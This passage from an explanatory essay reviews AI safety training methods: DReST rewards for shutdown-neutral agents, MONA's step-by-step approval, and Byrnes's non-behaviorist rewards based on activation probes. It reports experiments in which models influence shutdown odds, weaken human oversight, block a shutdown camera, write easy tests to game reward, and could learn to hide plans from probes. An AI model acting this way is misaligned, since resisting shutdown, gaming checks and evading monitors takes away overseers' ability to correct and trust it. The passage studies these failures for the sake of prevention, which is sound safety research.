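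Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function for this called DReST and tried it on very simple agents. The agent plays the same small world many times in a row, without any memory of its earlier attempts. On attempt i, a coin worth c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number below 1.

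Suppose there are two run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run in eight of its first ten attempts. On the 11th, the multiplier is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for another long run and 0.9⁻³ ≈ 1.37 for a short one. The agent can't deliberately balance its choices because it can't remember them, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as possible.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on grids no larger than five by five squares, where a button delays shutdown. On 200 new grids, networks trained with the ordinary reward almost always chose the same episode length and scored 0 for neutrality. DReST networks scored about 0.75 out of 1, roughly what an agent would get by choosing one length 79% of the time. The DReST networks collected about 74% of the coins available for the length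 they chose, while the ordinary-reward networks collected 64% to 67%. The researchers suspect that the randomness helped prevent the networks from memorising their training grids.

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. On questions where it could gain by influencing a human overseer and weakening the oversight, it did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a version trained on the ordinary reward. According to a later forum post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. They then tested a different kind of choice, in which a model doing a task such as writing a speech for a mayor could give something up to make an early shutdown less likely.

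| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximised its average score would change the odds of shutdown, but a neutral one would not, because doing so would make its speech worse no matter when the shutdown came. After training, the average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. For both models, influencing shutdown was the most likely answer to more than half the questions before training and to almost none afterwards.

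The training data contained no questions of this type, so this is a sign that the behaviour generalises. But a 30% chance is still far from zero, and the models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, not facing a real one while carrying out a task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tries to shift a much smaller model towards accepting shutdown by editing its activations, notes that choosing to keep running in tests like these does not show that a model aims to preserve itself. Choosing to stop is equally weak evidence that it has no such aim.

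Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent can lose. If pressing the button would let the agent collect far more coins, it still presses only about half the time, and its loss grows with the number of coins it misses. With only two possible lengths, however, it can't lose more than about half of what it could have collected, and in the mayor's example the loss from neutrality is half a point out of 6.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

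A more worrying gap is that neutrality only rules out accepting a lower score to avoid shutdown. The later tests included questions where influencing shutdown also improved the score for every possible run length. Qwen then favoured influencing it, as the theory predicts, while Llama had become reluctant to do so at all. A neutral robot would shut the kitchen door because that makes it faster however long it runs, even though it also puts the off switch out of the parents' reach.

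DReST doesn't need language, and its signal is unusually easy to get right because run length is easy to observe, so Thornley hopes it will work as a backstop when an agent's other goals are wrong. But during training, the agent must face the same situation repeatedly with no memory of its earlier choices. An agent that remembered everything and learned continuously could alternate between long and short runs without becoming neutral about run length. Later training on an ordinary reward could also bring back the preference for longer runs.

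### Approval for each step

Some of the worst behaviour takes several steps to set up. The robot in an earlier example learned to shut the door so that nobody would interrupt it later. Suppose shutting the door takes 1 step and saves 4 later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the later saving to the earlier action, giving it a net gain of 3 steps, so training makes the robot more likely to shut the door.

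*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", breaks that connection. Training scores each action by

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Nothing that happens later feeds back into the score. Shutting the door now earns −1 plus whatever the overseer thinks of it, and a parent who sees no good reason for it would not approve. The robot can still learn to make useful preparations, such as clearing a path before lifting the kettle, as long as the overseer understands why they help.

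The researchers tested MONA on small games and on language models. In one gridworld, the agent earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera should end the game after the first box. Ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera with one box so that it can push in more. An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn this, because blocking the camera earns nothing by itself. In a programming task, a language model writes tests for a piece of software and then the software itself. Ordinary training favours tests that are easy to pass, because the model is rewarded when the software passes them. MONA instead scores the tests on their own quality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the programming task as an example of MONA avoiding such cheating in language-model agents.

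MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. If the overseer can't see steam, the robot can still win approval for swinging a boiling kettle over the child. The researchers accept this limitation because cheating within one step is easier to notice and fix than cheating spread over twenty.

The drawback is that the agent can't easily become wiser than its overseer about the distant future. MuZero got good at chess by finding moves whose value appeared much later, and an overseer would have to recognise that value immediately. This limit seems acceptable for a kitchen robot, since parents don't need it to clear a table in a brilliant way they can't understand.

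The method is hard to apply when an agent takes many steps. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second would need 50 approvals a second. The overseer could approve short sequences of movements instead, but each sequence would be long enough to hide a dangerous swing. A person can't give 50 approvals a second, so the overseer would probably be a vision-language model. The gridworld shows that the method doesn't need language in principle, but a good overseer probably needs it.

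MONA is more likely than the other methods to keep working as the agent continues to learn, because it is part of how the agent learns. Training strengthens a new habit only if the overseer approves of it. The overseer would still have to understand each new idea, and Byrnes doubts this is possible when an agent has spent months developing a plan. An overseer could probably keep up with an agent that is learning to clear a table.

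### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Most of these schemes seem to use what Byrnes calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. MONA's approval and the DReST reward both fit that description. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes says he expects such rewards to fail as a classifier's verdicts would, by teaching the agent not to get caught. The agent would then scheme, which he defines as pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible.

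His alternative is to let the reward depend on the agent's thoughts too:

behaviorist: r = f(situation, action)

non-behaviorist: r = f(situation, action, internal activations).

One kind already exists. A curiosity reward pays the agent for being surprised, for example in proportion to

‖what it predicted − what it then observed‖².

Two agents can make the same movement with the same result and get different rewards, because one expected that result and the other didn't.

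In the kettle example, a non-behaviorist reward could penalise the robot for planning to swing the kettle over the child once the parents have left, even if it never carried out the plan. People seem to have something like this, since many feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes would like to give AI systems similar drives, but he regards designing such a reward as an open problem.

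The Sokoban experiments give some support to this idea, since researchers were able to read the network's planned route from its activations. A similar probe for the kettle's route could supply a training penalty directly, without using language.

The robot could learn to represent dangerous routes in a way the probe doesn't recognise, and penalising a model whenever a probe detects deceit carries the same risk. Byrnes accepts that his argument about scheming applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards, and it isn't clear which ones it doesn't apply to.

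If the robot keeps learning, its network changes, so a probe trained on its activations in March may misread them by June. Engineers could retrain the probe regularly, but they would need fresh labels each time, and the new training data might come from a robot that had already learned to plan around the old probe.
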